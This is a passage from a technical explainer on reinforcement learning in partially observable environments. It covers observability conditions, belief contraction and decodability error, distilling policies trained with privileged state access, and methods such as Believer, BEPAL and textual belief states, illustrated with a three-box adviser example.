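$$s_t = \psi_t(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

for some unknown function $\psi_t$. They prove that this is equivalent to the complete history determining the state. The condition covers $k$-step decodable environments whatever $k$ is. It also covers any environment with a known start and deterministic transitions, even one without useful observations. The three boxes fail it however many questions the agent asks, because the adviser might have been guessing every time.

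### Observations that are informative on average

After enough answers from the adviser, the agent can be almost certain where the reward is, though no single answer is conclusive. To model such environments, we assume that each observation depends only on the current state, and we write the observation model as a matrix $\mathbf{Z}$ with one column per state. If the agent's belief is $b$, its forecast of the next observation is $\mathbf{Z}b$.

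Liu and colleagues call an environment $\alpha$-weakly revealing, for some $\alpha > 0$, if $\lVert \mathbf{Z}x \rVert_2 \ge \alpha \lVert x \rVert_2$ for every vector $x$, which means that the smallest singular value of $\mathbf{Z}$ is at least $\alpha$. The adviser's matrix has $\frac23$ on the diagonal and $\frac16$ everywhere else. Its singular values are 1, $\frac12$ and $\frac12$, so $\alpha = \frac12$.

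The definition concerns mixtures of states because two mixtures can look the same even when every pair of states looks different. For example, suppose two lamps can each be on or off, and at each step a sensor reports on one of them, chosen at random. Each of the four states produces a different distribution of reports. But an even mixture of "both on" and "both off" produces the same distribution as an even mixture of "only the left on" and "only the right on". So if the lamps change at random at every step but either always match or always differ, the agent will never find out which.

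Liu and colleagues prove that a learner in a weakly revealing environment needs only polynomially many episodes to find a nearly optimal policy. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, picks the model whose optimal policy has the highest predicted reward, and follows that policy. If the policy earns less than predicted, the new data help to rule the model out. The number of episodes must grow as $\alpha$ shrinks, and nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently, since it has to solve a planning problem in every round.

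When there are more states than observations, a single observation cannot distinguish all the mixtures, so Liu and colleagues also define a version in which the next $m$ observations together do. This version relies on future observations, which an agent doesn't have when it must act, whereas Efroni's condition uses observations up to the present. For example, a card that lies face down until the end of a round is revealing in Liu's sense, because its value is shown later and a learner can find out how the cards behave, but the history doesn't help anyone guess the card in time to act on it. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) extends the same conditions to games with several players.

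A closely related condition measures the distance between probability distributions directly. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, call an environment $\gamma$-observable if any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ satisfy

$$\lVert \mathbf{Z}b - \mathbf{Z}b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma \lVert b - b' \rVert_1.$$

Even-Dar and colleagues introduced the condition in 2007. It requires that two agents that disagree about the state also disagree, at least $\gamma$ times as much, about what they will observe next. One of Golowich's examples is a noisy sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. The adviser works the same way, so it has $\gamma = \frac12$. Liu and colleagues prove that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ by at most a factor that depends on the numbers of states and observations, so an environment that meets one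 condition meets the other.

Observability makes planning much easier. Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm that takes the model of an environment with episodes of $H$ steps and finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in time

$$H\,(|O||A|)^{C \log(|S|H/\epsilon)/\gamma^4},$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial: the exponent isn't fixed, but it grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

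They also argued that no algorithm could do much better. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved the hypothesis by giving a faster algorithm, and OpenAI published another in the same week. As Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, so whether observable environments allow faster planning is now an open question.

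Golowich and colleagues used the same hypothesis to argue that planning stays hard when only pairs of states look different, as with the lamps. Their conclusion is easier to defend because it would also follow from the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes time $2^{n^c}$ for some $c > 0$, which the new algorithms don't come close to refuting.

### Forgetting the distant past

The planning algorithm is fast because it ignores most of the history. Let $b_t^L$ be the belief of an agent that started from equal probabilities $L$ steps ago and applied Bayes' rule to everything since. The belief contraction error is its average distance from the exact belief:

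$$\varepsilon_t^{\text{contract}}(L) = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert b_t - b_t^L \rVert_1.$$

It lies between 0 and 2. Belief contraction means that the error becomes small for a short window.

Suppose an agent has questioned the adviser so often that it is practically certain where the reward is. A second agent with the same model remembers only the latest answers. If it remembers none, it assigns probability $\frac13$ to each box, and the distance between the two agents' beliefs is 1.33. The average distance is 1.00 if it remembers one answer, 0.80 with two and 0.51 with four.

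Golowich and colleagues explain why observability has this effect. Let two agents start with beliefs $b$ and $b'$ and see the same things. A transition cannot increase the divergence between their beliefs, because it applies the same random change to both. An observation can push them apart in an unlucky case, but on average it brings them together:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_o \,\|\, b'_o)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, b') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbf{Z}b \,\|\, \mathbf{Z}b'),$$

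where $b_o$ and $b'_o$ are the beliefs after observation $o$, and $o$ follows the forecast of the agent with the correct belief $b$. The divergence falls by the amount that the two forecasts disagreed, and observability forces them to disagree as long as the beliefs do.

On its own, this argument needs a window that grows like $1/\epsilon$ to guarantee an error of $\epsilon$, and planning needs errors so small that the window would be longer than the episode. Golowich and colleagues also track how much the divergence varies from one observation to the next, which lets them prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the window length $L$. A window of length logarithmic in $1/\epsilon$ is therefore enough.

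Their constants are enormous, though. The detailed proof guarantees only that the error shrinks by a factor of $1 - \gamma^4/2^{40}$ per step. For the adviser, this guarantees nothing until the window holds tens of trillions of answers. In the calculation above, four answers cut the error by more than half. The theorem describes how the necessary window grows with the size of the problem, but an engineer still has to find its length by experiment. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) bases a learning algorithm for unknown environments on a version of this result that allows many starting beliefs besides equal probabilities.

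### Predictable states and learnable beliefs

Contraction concerns how much history an agent needs to find its belief. It doesn't imply that the belief, once found, identifies the state. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure that separately with the decodability error,

$$\varepsilon_t^{\text{decode}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_s b_t(s)\big].$$

This is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong when its belief is exact. It measures irreducible uncertainty.

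For the three boxes, the decodability error is $\frac23$ before any answers and $\frac13$ after one. If a second answer agrees with the first, the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong falls to $\frac19$. If it disagrees, that probability rises to $\frac59$. The two cases are equally likely, so the decodability error after two answers is their average, which is still $\frac13$. The agent has a better idea of how far to trust its guess after the second answer, but it doesn't guess right more often. A third answer lowers the error to $\frac29$.

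Decodability and contraction can each hold without the other. Suppose a fair coin is flipped at every step and the agent never sees the result. The agent can't guess it correctly more than half the time, but the exact belief is always $\frac12$, and a network can learn to output that almost at once. Now suppose a screen shows a four-digit code at the start of an episode and the agent needs it fifty steps later, much as in the maze of Lambrechts and colleagues. The full history determines the code, but an agent that remembers only the last ten steps is left with 10,000 equally likely codes.

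| Hidden state | Decodability error | Contraction error, ten-step window |
|---|---|---|
| a number on permanent display | 0 | 0 |
| a fair coin, tossed afresh at every step, never shown | 0.5 | 0 |
| a code, shown once fifty steps ago | 0 | 1.9998 |
| a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads, tossed once, never shown | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A longer memory is all an agent needs to predict the code fully, but neither a longer memory nor a larger network would improve its predictions of the coin.

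The last row shows a limitation of the contraction error. The error is 0.4 only because the window starts from equal probabilities. A network that had learned from data that heads comes up 70 per cent of the time would have the exact belief without remembering anything. So although contraction makes a belief learnable from a short window, a belief can be easy to learn without it.

### Running a state policy on a belief

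Policy distillation starts from a policy that sees the true state. One way to make it work for an agent that doesn't is to sample a state from the agent's belief and do whatever the state policy would do there. Song and colleagues bound what this loses. Let $\pi^S$ be the state policy, $\hat\pi$ the same policy run on a learned belief $\hat b_t$, and $J$ the expected total reward, which cannot exceed 1. Then

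$$J(\pi^S) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2 \sum_t \varepsilon_t^{\text{decode}} + \sum_t \mathbb{E}\, \lVert b_t - \hat b_t \rVert_1.$$

The decodability errors are averages over the histories that arise when the policy runs on the exact belief, and the distances are averages over those that arise when it runs on the learned one. The bound separates irreducible uncertainty, measured by the decodability errors, from estimation error, measured by the distances. Better training can reduce only the sum of the distances.

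The factor of 2 comes from the sampling. Under the exact belief, the true state and the sampled state are independent draws from the same distribution. If the most likely state has probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the draws agree with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, so they differ with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. The errors add up over time because a wrong action can put the agent on a path that the state policy would not have taken.

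If the agent gets one free answer and must then open a box, the state policy always wins. Sampling from $\frac23, \frac16, \frac16$ wins half the time, so its loss is 0.50, while the bound is $2 \cdot \frac13$, or 0.67. For the overconfident network from the first section, with its 0.95, 0.025, 0.025, the bound is 1.23, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. The network loses only 0.36, because its overconfidence means it rarely samples the less likely boxes. The estimation term is a worst case, and a bad belief doesn't always lead to bad actions.

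A more serious difficulty is that a policy made for the true state never gathers information. In the original game, where asking for advice reduces the reward, the state policy opens the right box immediately. If it has only the starting belief, it opens a random box and wins a third of the time, while an agent that asks first has an expected reward of about 0.70. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption such as low decodability error is needed to rule out such cases.

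Cai and colleagues show that imitation can fail even when the agent has no information to gather. In their one-step problem with two states, two observations and two actions, a policy that imitates the state policy falls short of the best achievable reward by nearly $(1-\gamma)/4$, however much data it has. The state policy always has access to the state, so its actions don't show how much reward a mistake would lose, and an agent that has to guess the state needs that information.

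But some uncertainty is harmless. If the boxes change colour behind a screen, the decodability error rises, but the state policy still opens the same box. Song and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if uncertainty about the state policy's action replaces uncertainty about the state.

### The perturbed Block MDP

In a Block MDP, every observation belongs to exactly one state, so a single look is enough. Song and colleagues study what happens when the sensor occasionally fails. In their $\delta$-perturbed Block MDP, the observation is

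$$Z(o \mid s) = (1-\delta)\, \tilde Z(o \mid s) + \delta\, E(o \mid s),$$

where $\tilde Z$ identifies the state without error and $E$ can be anything, including an observation that points to the wrong state. The adviser fits the model with $\delta = \frac13$.

For $\delta$ below $\frac18$, Song and colleagues prove that the contraction error is at most $2\sqrt{|S|}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$. For an environment with three states, a sensor that fails once in a hundred readings, and a window of four, this bound is about 0.022. It is far more practical than the general theorem's bound, and it holds for any transitions.

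The decodability error, by contrast, depends on the transitions. If they are deterministic, each good reading adds to what the agent knows, and the transitions add no new uncertainty. The error then falls exponentially with time, and a state policy run on the exact belief loses a total of order $\delta$, however long the episode.

If instead the environment draws a new state at random at every step, earlier readings don't help identify the current state, however long the window. The agent faces the same doubt of up to $\delta$ each time. For such an environment, Song and colleagues prove that the behaviour of any policy without access to the state must differ from the state policy's by an amount of order $\delta H$, up to a constant limit. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a hundred steps, the two policies may behave very differently. Learning from reward remains easy, because each step is a separate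 guess and the learner doesn't have to match a policy with access to the state. Song and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots are consistent with this, since imitation did worse relative to reinforcement learning as they added motor noise.

### What access to the true state changes

If the learner in the combination lock example can see during training whether it is still on the good track, it can find the first right action in at most ten tries, then the second, and so on. A code of six actions then takes at most 60 attempts instead of up to a million. After training, the agent can't see whether it is on the good track, but it already knows the code.

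Cai and colleagues generalise this result. Under the deterministic filter condition, the learner sees each state together with the action and observation that led to it, so it can learn the function $\psi_t$ one step at a time. For an environment with 100 states, ten observations and four actions, that function has 4,000 entries per step, compared with the $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ windows of length ten. When acting, the agent uses each decoded state to decode the next. If the probability of any decoding mistake during an episode is at most $\epsilon$, the loss is at most $H\epsilon$.

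| Environment | Without true states in training | With true states in training |
|---|---|---|
| $k$-step decodable | episodes and computing time exponential in $k$ | both polynomial, even if $k$ is unknown |
| $\gamma$-observable | both quasi-polynomial | episodes polynomial, time quasi-polynomial |
| no special structure | episodes exponential in the worst case | episodes polynomial, but planning still PSPACE-hard |

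Privileged state information can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, because the learner can count transitions that it would otherwise have to infer. It helps little when each observation already identifies the state, and the saving also depends on the algorithm. Cai and colleagues prove that a plain actor-critic method whose critic sees the true state still needs more than polynomially many episodes in observable environments, under standard assumptions about computational hardness. Deciding what to do under uncertainty also remains hard even with access to true states, so the computing time in the table becomes polynomial only when no uncertainty is left.

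In the observable case, Cai and colleagues first learn an approximate belief and then use it to weight the critic's value estimates. Learning the belief takes polynomial data and time. Bad estimates for states that training almost never reaches could make the learned model unobservable even though the real environment is observable, so they cut those states out of the model and redirect their probability elsewhere.

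Cai and colleagues also ran small tests, with two or three states and up to ten steps. Imitating the state policy had the highest average reward in each of eight groups of problems that met the deterministic filter condition, although some of the leads were far smaller than the reported spread.

### When observations carry no information

If every state produces the same observations, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both zero. Liu's guarantee for learning and Golowich's for planning then no longer apply, and the lock shows that the problem can be hard in this case. Golowich and colleagues note that one of the classic proofs that planning is hard uses environments with no observations.

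Other guarantees depend on the dynamics. The deterministic filter condition still holds if the start is known and the transitions are deterministic. Contraction still holds if the environment's state quickly stops depending on its past, as with the fair coin. But if the hidden state persists, nothing corrects a wrong starting belief. An agent that starts with a belief of 50 per cent for the 70 per cent coin will still be at 50 per cent after a thousand steps.

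Song's bound holds for a fair coin, but it reaches 1, the largest possible loss, after a single step. Training on true states can teach a network that the biased coin favours heads, which removes the estimation error. The remaining 30 per cent chance of a wrong guess cannot be reduced.

### Several agents

With several agents, it matters who can decode the state. Cai and colleagues study games in which each agent has its own reward, and they assume that each agent can determine the state from the common information and its own private information. Under this condition and a restriction on information sharing, they prove that polynomial data and computing time are enough to learn an approximate equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains much by deviating alone. Training has to cover such deviations, because a decoder trained only on the expected course of play might fail once an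 agent departs from it.

An equilibrium for a team with a shared reward can still be far from the best joint policy. But if every member knows the state, the team can agree on a joint policy in advance and act like a single controller. This removes the main source of difficulty in a Dec-POMDP.

Cai and colleagues prove that finding even a weak kind of equilibrium is still PSPACE-hard when the agents could determine the state by pooling what they know. The result holds when the model is known, so access to true states in training cannot help.

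They also cover games in which nobody can decode the state but the joint observations are $\gamma$-observable. In these games, the agents learn to approximate the common information state from a compressed version of the common information. Learning takes a polynomial amount of data and quasi-polynomial time for several patterns of information sharing.

Both results assume that the common information state doesn't depend on the policies the agents have used so far. Agents that share their whole histories satisfy this assumption, but agents that share nothing almost never do, because each agent's private history contains the actions it took under its policy.

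Agents A and B from the previous section also fail it. A's move acts as a sensor for B. If A always goes to the named box, or always to the next one along, then $\gamma = 1$. If A follows the advice half the time, $\gamma = \frac12$, and if A moves at random, $\gamma = 0$. A's choice of how to move therefore partly determines how much B's history reveals.

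## What a belief model is trained to predict

Engineers can calculate exact beliefs from the rules of the environment only in small problems. In larger ones, they train a belief model to predict something that their data contain. A simulator can supply the true state as the target. Without one, the data contain only the agents' observations, actions and rewards, and a model can learn to predict later parts of that record from earlier ones. The model may discard information that doesn't help it predict the target, so the choice of target affects what the learned belief contains.

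### Learning a distribution from single states

A simulator pairs each history with one true state rather than a distribution, but single states are enough to teach the network the exact belief. Suppose that in 900 episodes the agent has heard one answer from the unreliable adviser, naming box 1. The reward will be in box 1 about 600 times and in each of the others about 150 times. The network has the same input in all 900 episodes, so it must give the same output, and the output with the lowest average logarithmic loss is $\frac23, \frac16, \frac16$.

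Let $b_h$ be the exact belief after history $h$ and $q(s \mid h)$ the learned one. Multiplying and dividing by $b_h(s)$ inside the logarithm splits the loss into the two parts from the first section, and averaging over states and histories gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(s \mid h)\big] = H(S \mid H) + \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_h \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid h))\big].$$

The first term on the right, the conditional entropy, is the average irreducible uncertainty, and the second is the average estimation error. Training can reduce only the second term, but the measured loss is the sum of both. The loss is usually computed with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

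A network that assigns $\frac13$ to each box has a loss of $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, wherever the reward is. That figure is compatible with a perfect model and with a useless one:

| What the history contains | Loss of a flat belief | Irreducible uncertainty | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no answer | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| one answer from the unreliable adviser | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| one answer from an adviser that always tells the truth | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

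Differences in loss are easier to interpret. If two networks read the same histories, the entropy cancels when their losses are subtracted, and the network with the lower loss is closer to the exact belief by that difference. When the histories differ, loss can change for other reasons. For example, if the adviser is truthful and the agent learns to ask before doing anything else, a perfect model's loss falls from 1.10 to 0 although the model hasn't improved.

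When the loss stops falling, an engineer can try a larger network, more data or a longer memory. If a larger network or more data lowers the loss further, that proves some estimation error remained. If nothing helps, the remaining loss may be irreducible, or the engineer may not have found the right network.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

A belief over three boxes can be written as three probabilities, but no network can list a probability for every possible image or arrangement of objects. Wang and colleagues instead train a conditional variational autoencoder to produce samples from the belief. It uses a random vector $z$, called a latent variable, to represent whatever the history does not determine.

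To produce a sample, the model draws $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal. A network called the decoder then turns the history and $z$ into a distribution over states, $p_\theta(s \mid h, z)$. The learned belief averages over all values of $z$:

$$p_\theta(s \mid h) = \int p(z)\, p_\theta(s \mid h, z)\, dz.$$

Training should make the logarithm of this quantity large for the true state. The integral is intractable, and estimating it by drawing random values of $z$ is wasteful, because most of them give the true state almost no probability. A second network, the encoder $q_\phi(z \mid s, h)$, therefore looks at the true state and proposes values of $z$ that could have produced it. Multiplying and dividing by the encoder's distribution gives

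$$
\begin{aligned}
\log p_\theta(s \mid h) &= \log \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\left[\frac{p(z)\, p_\theta(s \mid h, z)}{q_\phi(z \mid s, h)}\right] \\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(s \mid h, z) + \log p(z) - \log q_\phi(z \mid s, h)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(s \mid h, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid s, h) \,\|\, p(z)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Training maximises the last line, which is the evidence lower bound. Its first term is high when the decoder can recover the true state from $z$. The second term penalises the information about the state that the encoder puts into $z$.

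The minus sign before the divergence is easy to get wrong. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* reverses it in an intermediate line, although the final loss is correct. Suppose the agent has heard no advice and, for simplicity, $z$ takes one of three equally likely values. The decoder turns each value into a different box, and the encoder always picks the value for the true box. The first term is then 0 and the divergence is $\ln 3$, so the bound is −1.10, the logarithm of the correct probability, $\frac13$. With a plus sign, the bound would be +1.10, the logarithm of 3, which cannot be a probability.

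A decoder that ignored $z$ and output $\frac13$ for each box would score −1.10 too, so the bound doesn't force the model to use its latent variable. That is harmless if the decoder can express the whole belief by itself. The decoder in Wang's method outputs a single bell curve, so it needs $z$ to keep three boxes apart. (Diffusion models are another way to do this.)

The bound is lower than the true log-probability by the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of $z$ given $s$ and $h$. An autoencoder's training loss therefore includes this gap as well as irreducible uncertainty and estimation error, which makes the loss even harder to interpret. When the state is continuous, the loss can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1.

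Once the agent has to act without the true state, the encoder has no input, so engineers discard it and keep the decoder and the recurrent network that summarises the history. To form a belief, the agent draws several values of $z$ from $p(z)$ and decodes each one into a possible state. This works because the divergence term kept the encoder's distribution over $z$ close to $p(z)$ during training, so the decoder was trained on similar values.

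### Believer

Wang and colleagues call their complete method Believer. It starts from a small set of episodes in which the agent acted at random and the simulator recorded the true states. Training then has three phases.

In the first phase, Believer learns which parts of the state are worth predicting. One network encodes the state as $\phi(s)$ and another encodes the observation as $\psi(o)$. Together, the two codes are trained to predict the reward and both codes at the next step. Training penalises information in $\phi(s)$ but not in $\psi(o)$, so anything the agent can see ends up in $\psi(o)$, and anything irrelevant to reward ends up in neither. For the three boxes, $\phi(s)$ should contain the reward's location but not the agent's position, which is visible, or the boxes' colours, which don't matter.

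The second phase trains the autoencoder to predict $\phi(s)$ from the history. In the third, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy that receives the current observation and a set of samples from the belief. The belief model continues to train during this phase, because the histories change as the policy improves.

They tested Believer on five tasks:

- Sphinx, a grid with three boxes and an adviser that always tells the truth, for a charge of 0.2;
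- Lying Sphinx, on which the example of the unreliable adviser is based;
- NoisyTV Sphinx, in which the border of the grid flashes random colours;
- Cookie, in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of three corridors that the agent has to find and search;
- Escape Room, in which the agent sees only its surroundings and has to find a portal with the help of statues that point towards it.

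The comparison methods were a recurrent policy trained on reward alone, a sequential autoencoder that predicted future observations and rewards, and two actor-critic methods whose critics received the true state during training. Believer did best on all five tasks over five training runs per method. In Sphinx and Cookie, the only other method to do better than guessing was the actor-critic that corrects a known bias in such critics. In Escape Room, no other method tested reached the portal consistently. The researchers left out the sequential autoencoder there because reconstructing the images took too much computation.

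A further test varied the penalty for asking for advice in Sphinx from 0 to 0.3. With no penalty, every method learned a nearly optimal policy. At 0.2, Believer still learned one, and the bias-corrected actor-critic made some progress. At 0.3, only Believer learned to ask and then open the right box.

The charge matters so much because it determines how often an agent must follow advice for asking to be better than guessing. Suppose the agent is charged $c$ for advice, follows it with probability $p$ and otherwise opens a random box. Ignoring the discount factor, its expected reward is $\frac13 + \frac23 p - c$, compared with $\frac13$ for guessing. Asking is therefore better only if $p$ exceeds $1.5c$, which is 15 per cent for a charge of 0.1 and 45 per cent for a charge of 0.3. Below that threshold, training teaches the agent to stop asking. Believer avoids this because its belief model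 can already turn an answer into a location before the policy starts to learn.

The ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, show that access to true states isn't enough. When the belief model had to predict the whole state as an image, Believer failed in Sphinx and learned more slowly in Cookie. The image consists of 192 numbers, and the reward's location affects only those that mark the boxes, so a network can predict nearly all of the image without knowing that location. Removing the penalty on $\phi(s)$ made performance much worse in both tasks. Letting $\phi(s)$ include visible facts ruined performance in Sphinx, where a good code needs to identify only the right box, but not in Cookie, where it needs to contain much more.

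Believer is a single-agent method, and later work on teams builds on it. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* gives each agent its own autoencoder and combines it with a decentralised learning method to form Belief-I2Q. Agents with identical observations can share one model. The true states are available only during pre-training, when all the agents act at random. As the example of A and B showed, a teammate's move that is uninformative under a random policy can be decisive under a trained one. Wang and colleagues could keep correcting their belief model as behaviour changed, but a team without further access to true states can't do so in the same way.

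### Predicting teammates as an extra task

Engineers can also train the belief and the policy at the same time. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose such a method for teams, called BEPAL. Each agent has a recurrent memory and can broadcast its memory vector to the others. Its policy reads this vector, and so does a small extra network that predicts where its teammates are, how they will move and how much reward they can expect. The training loss is

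$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $L_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is the squared error of the predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Both losses shape the memory. After training, the engineers remove the extra network, so the agents act on a better memory but never output a belief.

In BEPAL, a central controller records every agent's movements and observations and supplies the correct answers for these predictions, so the method needs privileged state information beyond the agents' own experience.

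Over five training runs, BEPAL's agents generally needed fewer steps than earlier communicating teams to catch a stationary prey. On the largest open map, the average was 43.8 steps, compared with 53.8 for the best alternative. Huang and colleagues also removed the predictions one at a time:

| Predictions during training | Steps to catch the prey (limit 40) | Success rate in simulated football |
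|---|---|---|
| movement and reward | 22.2 | 83.6% |
| movement only | 24.5 | 73.0% |
| reward only | 36.9 | 19.1% |
| none | 39.4 | 8.4% |

Predicting movement mattered far more than predicting reward, probably because the critic already has to predict reward. The extra tasks made each round of training about 8 per cent slower.

Huang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in a later paper with the same title, extended the tests to a traffic junction and a robotic warehouse. Their agents began learning the warehouse task by imitating a hand-written teacher. Once the teacher was gone, the average reward of a broadcasting team fell to 0.04 without the predictions but reached 14.1 with them. When messages travelled through a network of neighbours, the predictions raised the average reward only from 12.3 to 13.3. Huang and colleagues suggest that messages passed along several links arrive too late for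 agents to form an accurate picture of the whole environment.

Both papers also report that teams did better when their predictions were more accurate. This is weaker evidence than the ablations because squared error, like logarithmic loss, combines the uncertainty in the exact belief with the model's own error. It is the variance of the exact belief plus the squared distance between the prediction and that belief's mean. Once one agent finds the prey and tells the others, the variance falls for every agent and the hunt is nearly over, so accuracy and success would rise together even if every team had an equally good model.

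Squared error also trains a network to predict an average. If the prey is equally likely to be in either of two corners, the best prediction is the point halfway between them, where the prey isn't. BEPAL's extra network therefore doesn't learn a belief in the strict sense, although the memory it reads may contain one.

### Learning from the record alone

When the true states are unavailable, a model can still learn by predicting what the agent will observe. If its summary of the history is enough to predict every possible future, the rest of the history adds no information about the future. In 2001, Littman and Sutton proposed the predictive state representation, which replaces hidden states with the probabilities of certain future observations, given certain actions.

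It is difficult to make a network build such a summary. The sequential autoencoder in Wang's experiments learned to predict future observations and rewards, but it never did better than guessing in Sphinx. The adviser's answer appears for a single step and doesn't affect the next few observations, so a network can predict those observations well without remembering the answer.

A network can also predict well from the raw history while leaving its summary empty. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, study this problem in language models trained on recorded text-adventure games to predict observations. The model reads the history and writes a list of facts about the current situation. In the strict design, it must then predict the next observation using only that list and the chosen action. In a "leaky" design, it can still read the history when predicting,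 so it could predict just as well without writing anything useful in the list.

Gradients can't pass through written text, so Gao and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The model writes several lists for each history, then several updated versions of each list. For each updated list, it writes several predicted observations. Each prediction receives a reward for the facts it gets right, and each list receives the average reward of the predictions that follow from it.

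The largest model tested predicted the most complex observations in the game TextWorld about equally well in both designs, scoring 0.71 out of 1 in the strict one and 0.69 in the leaky one. But the strict design's lists better matched the facts needed for those observations, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.43. When a smaller model had to update its list for nine steps, the strict design scored 98 per cent higher, but this was still only 0.21 compared with 0.11. The researchers didn't test whether better lists lead to better actions.

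Gao and colleagues argue that if a strict model predicts perfectly, its list must contain everything in the history that matters for the next observation. This is true if each history always leads to the same list, but it can fail if the model picks its list at random, as theirs does in training. An agent that has heard no advice could write "the reward is in box 1" a third of the time, and likewise for the other boxes. Its predictions would be right on average, since it would expect a reward from box 1 a third of the time, but each time it would be recording a guess as a fact. They avoid random lists in their evaluation by always using the model's most likely next word.

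### Predicting the model's own next summary

Recurrent networks have to compress the history into a memory of fixed size. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can look up any earlier part of their input, so they don't have to summarise it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training target that makes them do so. Let $x_t$ be the $t$-th token, a word or other unit of the input, and $m_t$ the vector that the transformer computes after reading it. The usual target is the next token, $x_{t+1}$, predicted from $m_t$. The added target is the next vector, $m_{t+1}$, which a small network predicts from $m_t$ and $x_{t+1}$.

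Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, $m_t$ contains everything in the history that matters for all future tokens. One can calculate the probabilities of the next token from $m_t$, and then $m_{t+1}$ from $m_t$ and that token. Repeating these two steps gives the probability of any continuation without looking at the history again. They call such a vector a belief state, but it doesn't have to contain a distribution over hidden states.

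One test used taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. Every model proposed a legal next turn every time, so that measure couldn't distinguish them. The researchers then gave each model two different routes to the same junction, with the same destination. A model that had summarised its position would continue both routes identically. The ordinary transformer did so in 65 per cent of cases and the new model in 71 per cent. When random detours interrupted the routes, the ordinary transformer produced valid journeys 85 per cent of the time and the new model 95 per cent, although a transformer trained to predict several tokens at once matched the new model.

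The turns determine which junction the taxi is at, so all the remaining failures are due to the models. The test is therefore a good measure of whether a network can summarise a history, but it doesn't show how the network handles a position that the history doesn't determine.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33 to 55 per cent when the model predicted one vector ahead. Predicting eight steps ahead raised it to 58.7 per cent, slightly more than the 57.3 per cent from predicting eight extra tokens directly. In ordinary language modelling with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on standard tests rose only from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent.

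### Questions about the history

Engineers can also specify what a summary should contain by choosing questions that must be answerable from it. In *Descriptive History Representations* (Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads a user's history and writes a short profile, and another has to answer questions from the profile alone. An exact belief fits this scheme if the questions are "how probable is state $s$?" for every $s$.

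In the experiments, the history was ten of a user's film or clothing ratings. Each question was which of two other items the user would prefer, and the answers came from the user's later ratings. The researchers rewarded the models for correct answers and for good recommendations based on the profile. For films, training raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 62 to 82 per cent and its recommendation score from 0.68 to 0.92. For clothes, accuracy rose only from 69 to 74 per cent.

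A smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, improved from 37 to 74 per cent on films. Guessing between two items should be right about half the time, so part of that gain may come from learning the required answer format. Tennenholtz and colleagues also found that recommendations generally improved with more questions. The method doesn't need true states, but somebody has to think of the right questions.

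### What the record cannot teach

If two hidden states lead to the same probabilities for everything in the record, whatever the agents do, a model cannot learn from any amount of such data to tell them apart or to estimate how common each one is. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and is never shown. A model trained on observations, unlike one trained on true states, cannot learn those odds, and its summary may omit the coin entirely.

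This omission is often harmless. If the coin never affects an observation or a reward, an agent loses nothing by ignoring it, and training a model on true states wastes effort on it. The omission matters when the fact has consequences that are missing from the record. For example, a warehouse robot's log might contain camera images and delivery times but not whether the contents of a box broke. A summary could then predict the whole log perfectly and still omit how fragile each box is.

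A model can also miss facts that do affect the record. If the training data come from agents that never ask for advice or open a box, nothing in them depends on where the reward is. Training a model to predict only a few steps ahead does little to make it retain a code that the agent will need fifty steps later. Gao's method rewards the model for leaving out facts that don't improve its predictions, although longer forecasts got slightly better when the researchers added that reward. Teoh's chain of predictions avoids the short-horizon limit in principle, because each vector has to contain whatever is needed to predict the next one, but the proof assumes perfect predictions at every step. When a model drops a fact that is in the history, such as the code, the resulting uncertainty is estimation error, and a better training target can remove it.

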